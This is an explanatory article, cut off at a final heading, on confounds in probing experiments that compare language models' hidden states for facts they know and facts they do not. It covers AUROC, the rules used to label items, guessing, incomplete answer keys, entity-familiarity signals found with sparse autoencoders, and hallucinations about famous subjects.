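# Confounds in experiments that compare what language models know with what they do not know

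## What is being compared when known items are set against unknown ones?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns many facts in training and can later answer questions about them without consulting a source. It also answers questions about facts it never learned, usually just as fluently, so users cannot easily tell correct answers from invented ones. Researchers therefore want to know whether something inside the model differs between the two cases. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Other researchers have since looked for the same information inside models without changing them.

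Researchers usually sort questions into those the model can answer and those it cannot, then look for a difference in the model's internal activity. They generally find one, but identifying what it reflects is much harder, because the two groups of questions seldom differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

### The basic experiment

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran the experiment in nearly its simplest form. They put trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions were closed-book, meaning the prompt contained no supporting text, only three sample questions to show the format. Each model answered at temperature zero, so it always chose the most probable next token, and the researchers checked its answer against a reference answer. An item counts as known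 if the model answers it correctly under such a rule, and as unknown otherwise. "Known" therefore refers to a test result, and the test can misclassify an item, for instance when a guess happens to be right.

As the model processes a question, each layer computes a vector at every token, a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, and stored 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, one at the input and one after each layer. Both studies took the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question but generated nothing. A later hidden state would also reflect the answer's wording, and a classifier could then classify the answer by its style.

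The next step is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts the label, known or unknown. The model itself stays as it was. Moreno Cencerrado's team used about the plainest probe there is. They averaged the hidden states of the known items, averaged those of the unknown items, and subtracted the second average from the first:

w = μ(known) − μ(unknown)

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new question with hidden state h gets the score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a higher score puts the question further towards the known side. The team used 10,000 questions to pick the best layer and tested the probe on questions not used to fit it. They deliberately chose a simple probe because, if one direction separates the groups, the information can be read from the hidden state without an elaborate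 classifier. The probe did as well with 2,560 questions as with all 48,540.

### One AUROC by hand

Researchers usually sum up the scores in a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen known item scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose that a probe gave these scores to six questions:

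| Question | Topic | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | science | known | 0.9 |
| B | science | known | 0.6 |
| C | history | known | 0.4 |
| D | science | unknown | 0.7 |
| E | history | unknown | 0.4 |
| F | history | unknown | 0.1 |

Three known and three unknown items make nine pairs. A outscores D, E and F, which gives 3 points. B outscores E and F but not D, which gives 2. C outscores F, ties with E and scores below D, which gives 1.5. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72.

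With thousands of items, ranking all the scores together is quicker. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, a paper on diagnostic tests in medicine, gives a formula that subtracts the average rank of one group from that of the other, divides the difference by the total number of items and adds 0.5. Here the known items have an average rank of 4.17 and the unknown ones 2.83, so the result is again (4.17 − 2.83)/6 + 0.5 = 0.72.

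AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off, and an unequal mix of known and unknown items does not inflate it, though it can inflate accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of Kazei's 784 questions correctly, so a classifier that labelled every item unknown would have an accuracy of 70% but an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC does not correct for the model doing better in some subjects than in others. Suppose the probe in the example is replaced with a rule that scores every science question 1 and every history question 0. A and B each score above E and F (4 points) and tie with D (1 point); C ties with E and F (1 point) and scores below D. The total is 6 out of 9, or 0.67, which is three quarters of the way from chance to the probe's score. The rule gets there without using hidden states or information about any particular fact, because the model does better in science.

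### Nobody assigned the facts

Comparing known items with unknown ones is an observational study, because the researcher does not assign which facts the model knows. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns the drug at random, so the two groups differ, on average, in nothing else. Here, some facts are known because they appeared thousands of times in the training text, others because the question is easy or because the training text covers the whole topic well. The two groups will therefore tend to differ in whatever made the items known, as well as in the knowledge itself.

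Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, illustrates this with three labelled kinds of question: well-known facts, obscure facts, and facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of them correctly. As a result, well-known facts make up about 38% of the known items but only 10% of the unknown ones, while post-cutoff facts make up 40% of the known items and 72% of the unknown ones. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so a probe could score well on this set by detecting a recent year in the question, without detecting whether the model knows the fact.

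In a set of only famous old facts and recent ones, "correct" and "before the cutoff" would be almost the same label. Kazei partly remedies this with obscure questions. The model gets two thirds of them wrong, even though the answers probably appeared in its training text. One asks who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards (Rod Steiger), and the model confidently names somebody else.

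### Confounds

Comparing known and unknown items is meant to show whether having a fact affects a model's hidden state, but the question's topic confounds the comparison. A model learns more facts about topics that its training text covers well, and the words of the question shape the hidden state whatever the model knows. Known and unknown items would therefore have different hidden states on average even if having the fact had no effect.

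A confound is a property that differs between known and unknown items and could produce the observed result even if knowledge did not. The topic affects both whether the model has the fact and the model's hidden state, which creates what epidemiologists call a backdoor path between the two. Dyer (2025) explains in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* that holding the topic fixed blocks this path, and that a causal estimate requires the researcher to block every such path.

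Not every variable should be held fixed. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) point out in *On the definition of a confounder* that controlling for a variable can create bias where there was none, even when the variable fits the older textbook definition of a confounder as any prior variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. They define confounding first, and use it to define a confounder. The effect of A on Y is unconfounded given a set of variables S when Y_a ⊥ A | S, where Y_a is the value Y would take if A were set to a. In the experiment, this means that among questions alike in S, whether the model has the fact is independent of the hidden state that each question would produce with the fact, and of the one it would produce without it. They propose that a confounder is a member of some set S that meets this condition when no proper subset of S does.

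In probing experiments, controlling for a variable that knowledge itself affects can distort the comparison. For example, matching known and unknown items on the model's confidence in its answers would remove part of the effect under study. Excluding refusals can cause a less obvious distortion. If a model refuses both when it lacks the fact and when the question mentions a recent year, excluding the refused questions makes knowledge and recency correlated among the questions that remain, even if they were unrelated before.

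Four confounds come up again and again in experiments on factual questions:

- Recall strength: the known items may be mostly facts that the model produces every time, so that the probe separates strong recall from weak.
- Question difficulty: some questions defeat nearly every model, and the signs of a hard question are there in its wording.
- Source dataset: when the known items come from one collection of questions and the unknown items from another, length and phrasing can give the label away.
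- Topic imbalance: the share of known items differs from topic to topic, as in the table of six questions.

### Predicting errors and showing self-knowledge

Whether any of these does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A hospital, for example, might want a warning light for doubtful answers. If the model is weak on rare diseases, the light should come on for questions about them, even if it is responding only to the topic. When the goal is prediction, it is fine to use any feature that works, at least as long as the questions stay similar to those the tool was trained on.

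Medical researchers have long known the distinction between prediction and causation, but they still confuse the two fairly often. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals and found that 46 of them mixed up predictive and causal aims. They argue that confounding has no place in a purely predictive study. They worry more about the opposite mistake, drawing a causal conclusion from a good predictor. For example, medication use may predict death very well, but it would be foolish to advise patients to stop taking their medication in order to live longer.

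A probe that predicts a language model's errors does not necessarily show that the model represents what it knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, attribute this gap to the two sorts of information in the hidden state. One is about the question, such as its domain and type, and would be the same for any model, while the other is about the particular model, such as whether it has the fact. They count a prediction as self-awareness only if it comes from the information about the model. Their most telling example is SelfAware, an earlier dataset meant to test self-knowledge, which labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. That label is the same for any model or person, so a perfect score would show reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

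Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, make much the same distinction, between "public" features of the question and "private" states such as the success of a memory retrieval. They also found that pairs of their three models, all of similar size, were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Most of the labels that a probe has to predict are therefore the same across models, so a probe can be fairly accurate without detecting any private state.

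The results of the basic experiment are consistent with a probe that relies on the question rather than on what the model knows. Moreno Cencerrado's team also trained a predictor that had no access to the hidden states of the model under study, only to numerical summaries of the question text from a separate model. On trivia questions like those in training, it did slightly better than the probe. Their case for a signal specific to the model rests on other datasets. Kazei compared a probe for correctness on Qwen3-1.7B with four baselines built from features such as wording, domain and expected difficulty. The probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation from one test split to another. A near-tie does not prove that the probe relies on the question, since two predictors can reach the same score using different information, but it does mean that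 the score is no longer evidence of self-knowledge.

### P(IK) and the first attempt to separate the two

This worry dates from the start of this line of research. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", as a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a given question correctly. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question from the model. A question with 20 right and 10 wrong answers became 20 training examples of "I know" and 10 of "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole network with it, so P(IK) is not a probe in the sense above. It tests what a model can learn to estimate about itself, but doesn't establish whether the model had that estimate before this training. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.864 on unseen trivia questions and varied widely on other kinds of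 task.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant context. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The rise is sensible, but it fits an estimate of the question's difficulty just as well as an estimate of the model's own knowledge, because the article makes the question easier for any reader. The researchers conceded in a footnote that the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

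To find out, they took two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for A and 826 for B). Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's. Model B's was 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) only estimated general difficulty, both models would have given the same set of questions the higher average. Each gave its own set the higher average, so P(IK) must contain something specific to each model. The effect is small, around six points on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, and it does not have to come from knowledge of single facts. If A's training text was richer in geography, for example, A could have learned from its own record that it does well on geography questions.

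In a second test of that possibility, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. If the estimate draws on what a model has stored, each model should predict its own successes better than the other model does. This held for model B's successes, which B predicted with an AUROC of 0.872 and A with 0.846. But both models predicted A's successes with an AUROC of 0.863, even though B had a different training history.

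## How is an item labelled known or unknown, and when is the label wrong?

Both of Kadavath's tests start from lists of questions that each model got right, and those lists depend on how the researcher checks what the model knows. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, or pick the right answer from four options but never produce it without them. Researchers use several rules to label such questions known or unknown, and the choice of rule changes the label for a large share of questions.

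### The rule decides the label

The rule that takes the least compute, used by Moreno Cencerrado's team, checks a single answer generated at temperature zero, known as the greedy answer. That answer doesn't show how close in probability the alternatives were. If a model, when sampled, gives the right name 45% of the time and one particular wrong name 50% of the time, its greedy answer will usually be wrong. If it gives the right name only 30% of the time but spreads the rest over dozens of wrong names, its greedy answer will usually be right.

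Other rules sample many answers at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token partly random, and count the correct ones. The count then needs a threshold. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fact that the model produces in 30% of samples will therefore appear at least once in ten samples 97% of the time, and one that it produces in 5% of samples will appear 40% of the time. A stricter threshold gives very different results:

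| How often the model produces the fact | At least one of ten correct | More than half correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |

The wording of the prompt matters as well. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, needed to know which facts Google's PaLM 2-S model already had before they trained it further. They put each question in ten different prompts, each with four randomly chosen sample questions of the same type, and collected one greedy and 16 sampled answers per prompt. With these 170 answers they sorted the questions into four categories:

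- HighlyKnown: all ten greedy answers are correct.
- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are correct, but not all. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model answered Belmopan with one prompt and Punta Gorda, which is correct, with another.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

Their counts for one model on 81,700 training questions show how much the share labelled known depends on the rule. Requiring all ten greedy answers to be correct would label 24% of the questions known. Requiring only one of the ten would label 49% known, and accepting any correct answer among the 170 would label 66% known.

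The rule also changes which subjects the model appears to know. These are the shares of known items for four of their twelve question types under the strictest and the loosest rule:

| Question type | All ten greedy answers correct | Any of 170 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of this place? | 61% | 92% |
| Who is this person married to? | 22% | 56% |
| Where was this organisation founded? | 18% | 60% |
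| What type of music does this artist play? | 3% | 74% |

The model looks much better on marriages than on music under the strict rule, but much worse under the loose rule. This is probably because there are few musical genres, so 160 samples will often include the right one by luck.

Gekhman and colleagues checked their Unknown label by training the model on other questions and then testing it again on the Unknown ones. The model answered at most 3.2% of these correctly, so few of them were facts it could easily produce. The figure was higher when the researchers used fewer than ten prompts to assign the label, which means fewer prompts would have put more recallable facts in the unknown group.

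### Facts that a model has but does not produce

A model may answer wrongly because its parameters don't contain the fact, or because they do but the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each.

A fact counts as encoded, meaning stored in the parameters, if the model can reproduce it in its original setting. The model receives the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question that replaces it. It needs to pass only one of these two tasks, and it passes if more than half of its eight answers are right, excluding the few that the grader could not classify. To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass four ordinary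 questions without the passage. Two ask for the fact in the same direction as the text and two in reverse, for example asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. Another four questions are multiple-choice versions.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. So for these models, most items that a researcher would label unknown are facts they have stored, usually about less popular subjects.

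Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks for encoding but all four for knowledge, so a model that was slightly unreliable on every question would also show a gap. The definitions can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on the forward questions alone. A harder objection is that the passage might help the model work out an answer it never stored. The researchers had filtered out guessable completions, and they found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled, against at most 20% of those it had not encoded. That supports their interpretation, although facts that are easier to infer from the passage could also be easier to infer by reasoning.

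Most probing experiments use much smaller models, which encode fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. An unknown label therefore mostly indicates a missing fact in a very small model and mostly a failure of recall in a very large one. Two studies that apply the same labelling rule to models of different sizes may be studying different kinds of unknown items.

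In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model encodes but never produces. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates and scored each one with a linear probe, trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's input was the model's hidden state for a question and an answer together.

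On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that no other wording of the answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. Those 7.2% make up about one in eight of the questions on which 1,000 samples produced nothing correct. If the probe is right about them, no practical amount of sampling would label them correctly.

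Luck probably explains little of this, because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 in this study, so a random score would rarely rank a correct answer first. A bigger concern is that the probe may have learned, in part, to prefer answers written in the dataset's style. All the correct answers used to train it matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The answers added by hand were also in the dataset's style.

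### Right answers without the fact

An item can also be wrongly labelled known, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 items from CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study where models store facts. Each item is an unfinished sentence, and all 1,209 counted as known because GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) had completed them correctly.

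The researchers first tested whether the wording alone suggested the answer. They replaced the subject with a pronoun or a general term, so that "Tokyo is the capital city of" became "It is the capital city of", and looked for the original answer among the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the subject was a person, they also asked the model in which city or country the name was common, and again looked for the original answer. The wording alone could explain 335 items, the name alone 155, and both 20, for a total of 510, or 42% of the set. About 365 items, half of them already among the 510, concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. That left roughly 478 items, 40% of the set, as plausible cases of real recall.

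The 510 are only suspects, because the tests show that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. One is "MacApp, a product created by", with the answer Apple. A model might suggest Apple for any product and still know who made MacApp. The researchers got better evidence by adding noise to the model's representation of the subject. In 22 cases the answer became more likely, and in another 37 its probability fell by less than 40%, so in these cases the model can't have relied much on the subject. One such sentence says that somebody plays the sport of "ice", which leaves little for the model to recall. But this test misses guesses based on a name, because those also depend on the subject.

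Paraphrasing the question does not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut often leads to the same answer. Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. GPT-2 XL's prediction that Serok Nuvrome was a citizen of Ukraine met this criterion, although Nuvrome is an invented person whose name the researchers took from a fantasy name generator.

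They also showed that an average can hide such items. Earlier work had used causal tracing, which disturbs the model's representation of the subject, then restores the original hidden states one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. That work had pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. When Saynova's team analysed different kinds of item separately, they found a clear peak there only for the items they had selected as real recall. A nearly equal mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses still showed the peak, so a reader could have thought the result applied to all the items when it applied to only about a third.

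When questions have few possible answers, some items labelled known will be correct guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will get 70% right, the 40% it knows and half of the other 60%, so 43% of the items labelled known will be guesses. With four options, it would get 55% right, and 27% of the items labelled known would be guesses.

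Repeating the question helps to detect guessing if the guesses are independent. A model that guesses at random between two options gets more than half of eight attempts right 36% of the time, and one that guesses among four options does so less than 3% of the time. But many models repeat the same guess because they favour, for example, the second option. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the four options so that the right answer stood in each position twice in eight attempts, so a model that always chose the second option would score two out of eight and fail. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for the most familiar name on the list.

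Open questions can be easy to guess too. Gekhman and colleagues excluded questions about countries, capitals, languages, musical genres and occupations from *Inside-Out* for this reason. The 2024 study kept many of them, and its example of a WeaklyKnown fact is the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. The model's greedy answers included film director and actor, and its sampled answers included musician and the correct answer, journalist. These answers could as easily have come from guessing common occupations as from weak knowledge of the fact.

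### Incomplete answer keys

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key doesn't contain it. The simplest check, exact match, accepts only the wording in the key. When Gekhman and colleagues looked at 100 answers that had failed exact match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were correct but more or less specific than the key. One of their questions is "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer Hubbard County. The county is in Minnesota, but a model that answered "Minnesota" would get no credit. Neither would a model that gave the location of another American town called Benedict.

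The size of this error varies by subject. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 answers by hand and estimated that exact match recognised about 40% of the correct answers on record labels, 35% on authors, 20% on spouses and 19% on manufacturers. For example, the answer key lists "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus, so exact match would reject "Volvo". Sampling many answers reduces this error, since one of them may use the wording in the key.

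The usual remedy is to have another language model compare the answer with the key. The judge in *Inside-Out* rejected almost no correct answers, but about 9% of the answers it accepted for questions about manufacturers were wrong. Using the judge therefore greatly reduced the number of correct answers rejected but introduced a smaller error, accepting wrong answers, which also varied by subject.

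### Why errors that follow topic or format do more harm

Random label errors make a probe look worse than it is. Let a be the share of items labelled known that the model does not know, and b the share of items labelled unknown that it does know. If the errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

This is because AUROC compares pairs. When one item in a pair has the wrong label, the pair is really two known or two unknown items, and the probe's ranking will match the labels half the time. In the yes-or-no example, a is 0.43 and b is 0, so even a perfect detector of knowledge would score only 0.79. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the signal is weak, but random errors cannot create a false signal.

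Labelling errors that follow the format of the question can make a probe seem to detect knowledge when it only detects the format. For example, a model that knows none of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and 100 open questions, and has no chance of guessing the open ones, will still get about 50 of the yes-or-no questions right. Those 50 will be labelled "known". A probe that only detects whether a question is yes-or-no will give each of them the same score as the 50 yes-or-no questions the model got wrong, and a higher score than the 100 open ones. Since ties count as half, the probe's AUROC is (25 + 100)/150, or 0.83.

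Topics can have the same effect. If a model knew equally many facts about manufacturers and record labels, exact match would reject more of its correct answers on manufacturers, and a probe could score better by detecting that a question is about a manufacturer. Collecting more questions or testing on held-out ones does not help, because their known/unknown labels contain the same kinds of errors. Matching known items with unknown ones can even raise the share of wrong labels, if it discards mainly items with correct labels.

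A researcher can get cleaner labels by keeping only the clearest cases, for example HighlyKnown and Unknown items. In the 2024 data this would discard 42% of the questions overall, but 71% of those on musical genres and 20% of those on the country where a work was created. It would also make recall strength a worse confound, since the known items would all be facts that the model produces every time.

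## Can recall strength or a famous name pass for knowledge?

The clearest cases are also the most extreme. Their known items are mostly facts about famous subjects, and their unknown items mostly concern obscure or invented ones. A probe could separate these groups by detecting very strong recall, or just a familiar name, and still be unable to tell whether the model knows the answer in less clear cases.

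### Between the extremes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions many times each. It gets 400 of them right almost every time and another 400 wrong almost every time. On the other 200, it is right in 30–70% of its attempts. The researcher labels each question by the greedy answer, which happens to be right for half of the 200, and a probe gives these scores:

| Share of attempts correct | Labelled known | Labelled unknown | Probe score |
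|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | 400 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 30–70% | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Under 5% | 0 | 400 | 0.1 |

The 500 known and 500 unknown items make 250,000 pairs. The probe ranks 240,000 of them correctly and ties on the other 10,000, so its AUROC is (240,000 + 5,000)/250,000, or 0.98. The ties are all between uncertain questions, and on those 200 questions alone the AUROC is 0.5. Because the tied pairs make up only 4% of the total, chance-level performance on them lowers the overall AUROC by just 0.02. If the researcher had discarded the uncertain questions to get cleaner labels, the AUROC would have been 1.

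A warning about doubtful answers would be most useful on those 200 questions, but a low AUROC there doesn't always mean the probe is bad. If each label comes from a single sampled answer, many of the labels depend on luck. Suppose the recall rates are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. Even a score equal to the exact recall rate would then have an AUROC of only 0.63 (0.5 plus 0.13, the average gap between two randomly chosen rates). A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 on such questions would be close to the best possible.

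### A signal for recognised names

Unlike recall strength, which is at least a property of the fact in question, entity familiarity is a property of the name. It is how strongly a model's internal state indicates that the name appeared in its training data. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a signal of this kind in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B.

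The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had each model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded everything in between, so this experiment too compares extremes. The label also applies to the entity as a whole, so a film can count as known even if the model gets its director wrong.

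To find the signal they used sparse autoencoders. A hidden state is hard to interpret number by number, because a model represents many more properties than the vector has numbers, and each property is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a list of activations, one for each direction:

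a(x) = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network then rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

x̂ = a(x)W_dec + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero activations. The penalty makes the network represent each hidden state with few directions, which often correspond to recognisable properties. Each entry in a(x) is called a latent. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns without "known" and "unknown" labels. The researcher looks afterwards for latents that respond to the property of interest.

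Ferrando's team read the latents at the last token of each name. They scored each latent by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. A latent active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. They then took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the latent with the highest such score, excluding any active on more than 2% of random text. They did the same in reverse for unknown entities. The best latents were in the middle layers.

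The winning "unknown" latent activates on a player called Wilson Brown, a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". It also activates on "Michael Joordan", although most readers would know who was meant. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the latents for unknown entities were more active on them.

### What steering shows

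A latent that separates the groups could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction d to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

The researchers added the "known" or "unknown" direction to the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Each addition was about twice the length of the hidden state itself. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity, while adding the "known" direction lowered them slightly. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction,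 refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy a subject's attributes to the place where the model produces its answer. Adding the "unknown" direction also reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous.

This is good evidence that the model uses a recognition signal, but not that the signal tracks whether the model has the particular fact. In a language model of this kind, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that ask for the director, so the latents at the name have the same values whether the sentence goes on to ask for the director or the year of release. If the model knows only one of these facts, the latents at the name can't reflect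 that difference.

The Wilson Brown example supports the same conclusion. The model declined to say when Brown, a player who doesn't exist, was born, but after the "known" direction was added, it answered 1 August 1994. Steering made the model readier to answer without giving it any information about him.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, obtained a larger effect from a simpler direction, the average hidden state for famous Polish athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Subtracting enough of this direction from the hidden states of Gemma-4-12B raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, but they are a weak control because they garbled every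 output at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, and a model that produces nonsense can't refuse.

Refusal is an unreliable sign of what a model recognises, because it also depends on the developer's training. In the same paper, Gemma-4-12B refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of those about real cities. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about an entity. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. They suspect that the model follows a policy of caution about people. Yet GPT-5.4 also made factual claims about 22 of 100 entities that do not exist, and Llama 4 Scout did so about 91. A researcher who counts refused items as unknown may be measuring such a policy instead of the model's knowledge.

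Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that distinguishes right from wrong answers, using the hidden state after the end of the question, which can reflect both the name and what is being asked. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed details and causes still under investigation, so it may represent something like "this information is missing". But the wrong answers probably concerned less familiar entities on average, so familiarity could account for part of this score.

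### Errors about famous subjects

Familiarity and knowledge are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. The exceptions are when a model knows a fact about an obscure subject or gets one wrong about a famous subject. Correct answers about obscure subjects are rare, and some are lucky guesses. Errors about famous subjects are common enough to study, and they make the better test because a familiarity detector will class them as known, while a knowledge detector will class them as unknown.

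*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that models make by drawing on strong associations. For example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates him with that city, although he was born in Honolulu. For "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", the model has no such associations to draw on and produces a plausible American city, such as Portland.

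To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers ran 12,293 such prompts through LLaMA-3-8B and compared its next-token probabilities with and without attention to the subject's name. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. They called an error an associated hallucination if blocking attention to the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated one otherwise. The prompts produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

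The mix depends heavily on how popular the subject is. They sorted subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, and these are the results for the lowest and highest:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| High | 52% | 14% | 34% |

With 100 questions from each of these two groups, a rule that scored every popular subject 1 and every unpopular one 0 would have an AUROC of 0.79. Within either group, its AUROC would be 0.5. A probe that detects only famous names could therefore look quite good on a mixed set of questions.

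Cheang and colleagues then tested several predictors on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Predictor | Correct vs unassociated | Correct vs associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
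| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views come from outside the model and are the same for every fact about a subject, but they did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated hallucinations. On associated hallucinations, page views were useless and the probes lost most of their advantage over chance. An ordinary experiment would hide much of this difference, because only 16% of the errors are associated. If one probe had both scores in the table's first row, its AUROC on the natural mixture of errors would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89.

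The researchers also trained LLaMA to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated hallucinations as examples to refuse and 1,000 correct answers as examples to keep. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). The training had evidently taught it to refuse when it had few associations with the subject.

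The definition of an associated hallucination makes this result look somewhat stronger than it is. Every such error depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so the researchers selected the errors that most resemble recall. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and found the same resemblance when they disturbed hidden states instead. Most errors about popular subjects (34 of every 48) were unassociated, and probes may detect many of those. Comparing all correct and incorrect answers within the popular group would show more directly how well a probe can detect errors when it can't rely on fame. The probes' scores of 0.65 and 0.69 are above chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about correctness beyond familiarity, though not much that these probes could use.

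### Names that are obscure but real

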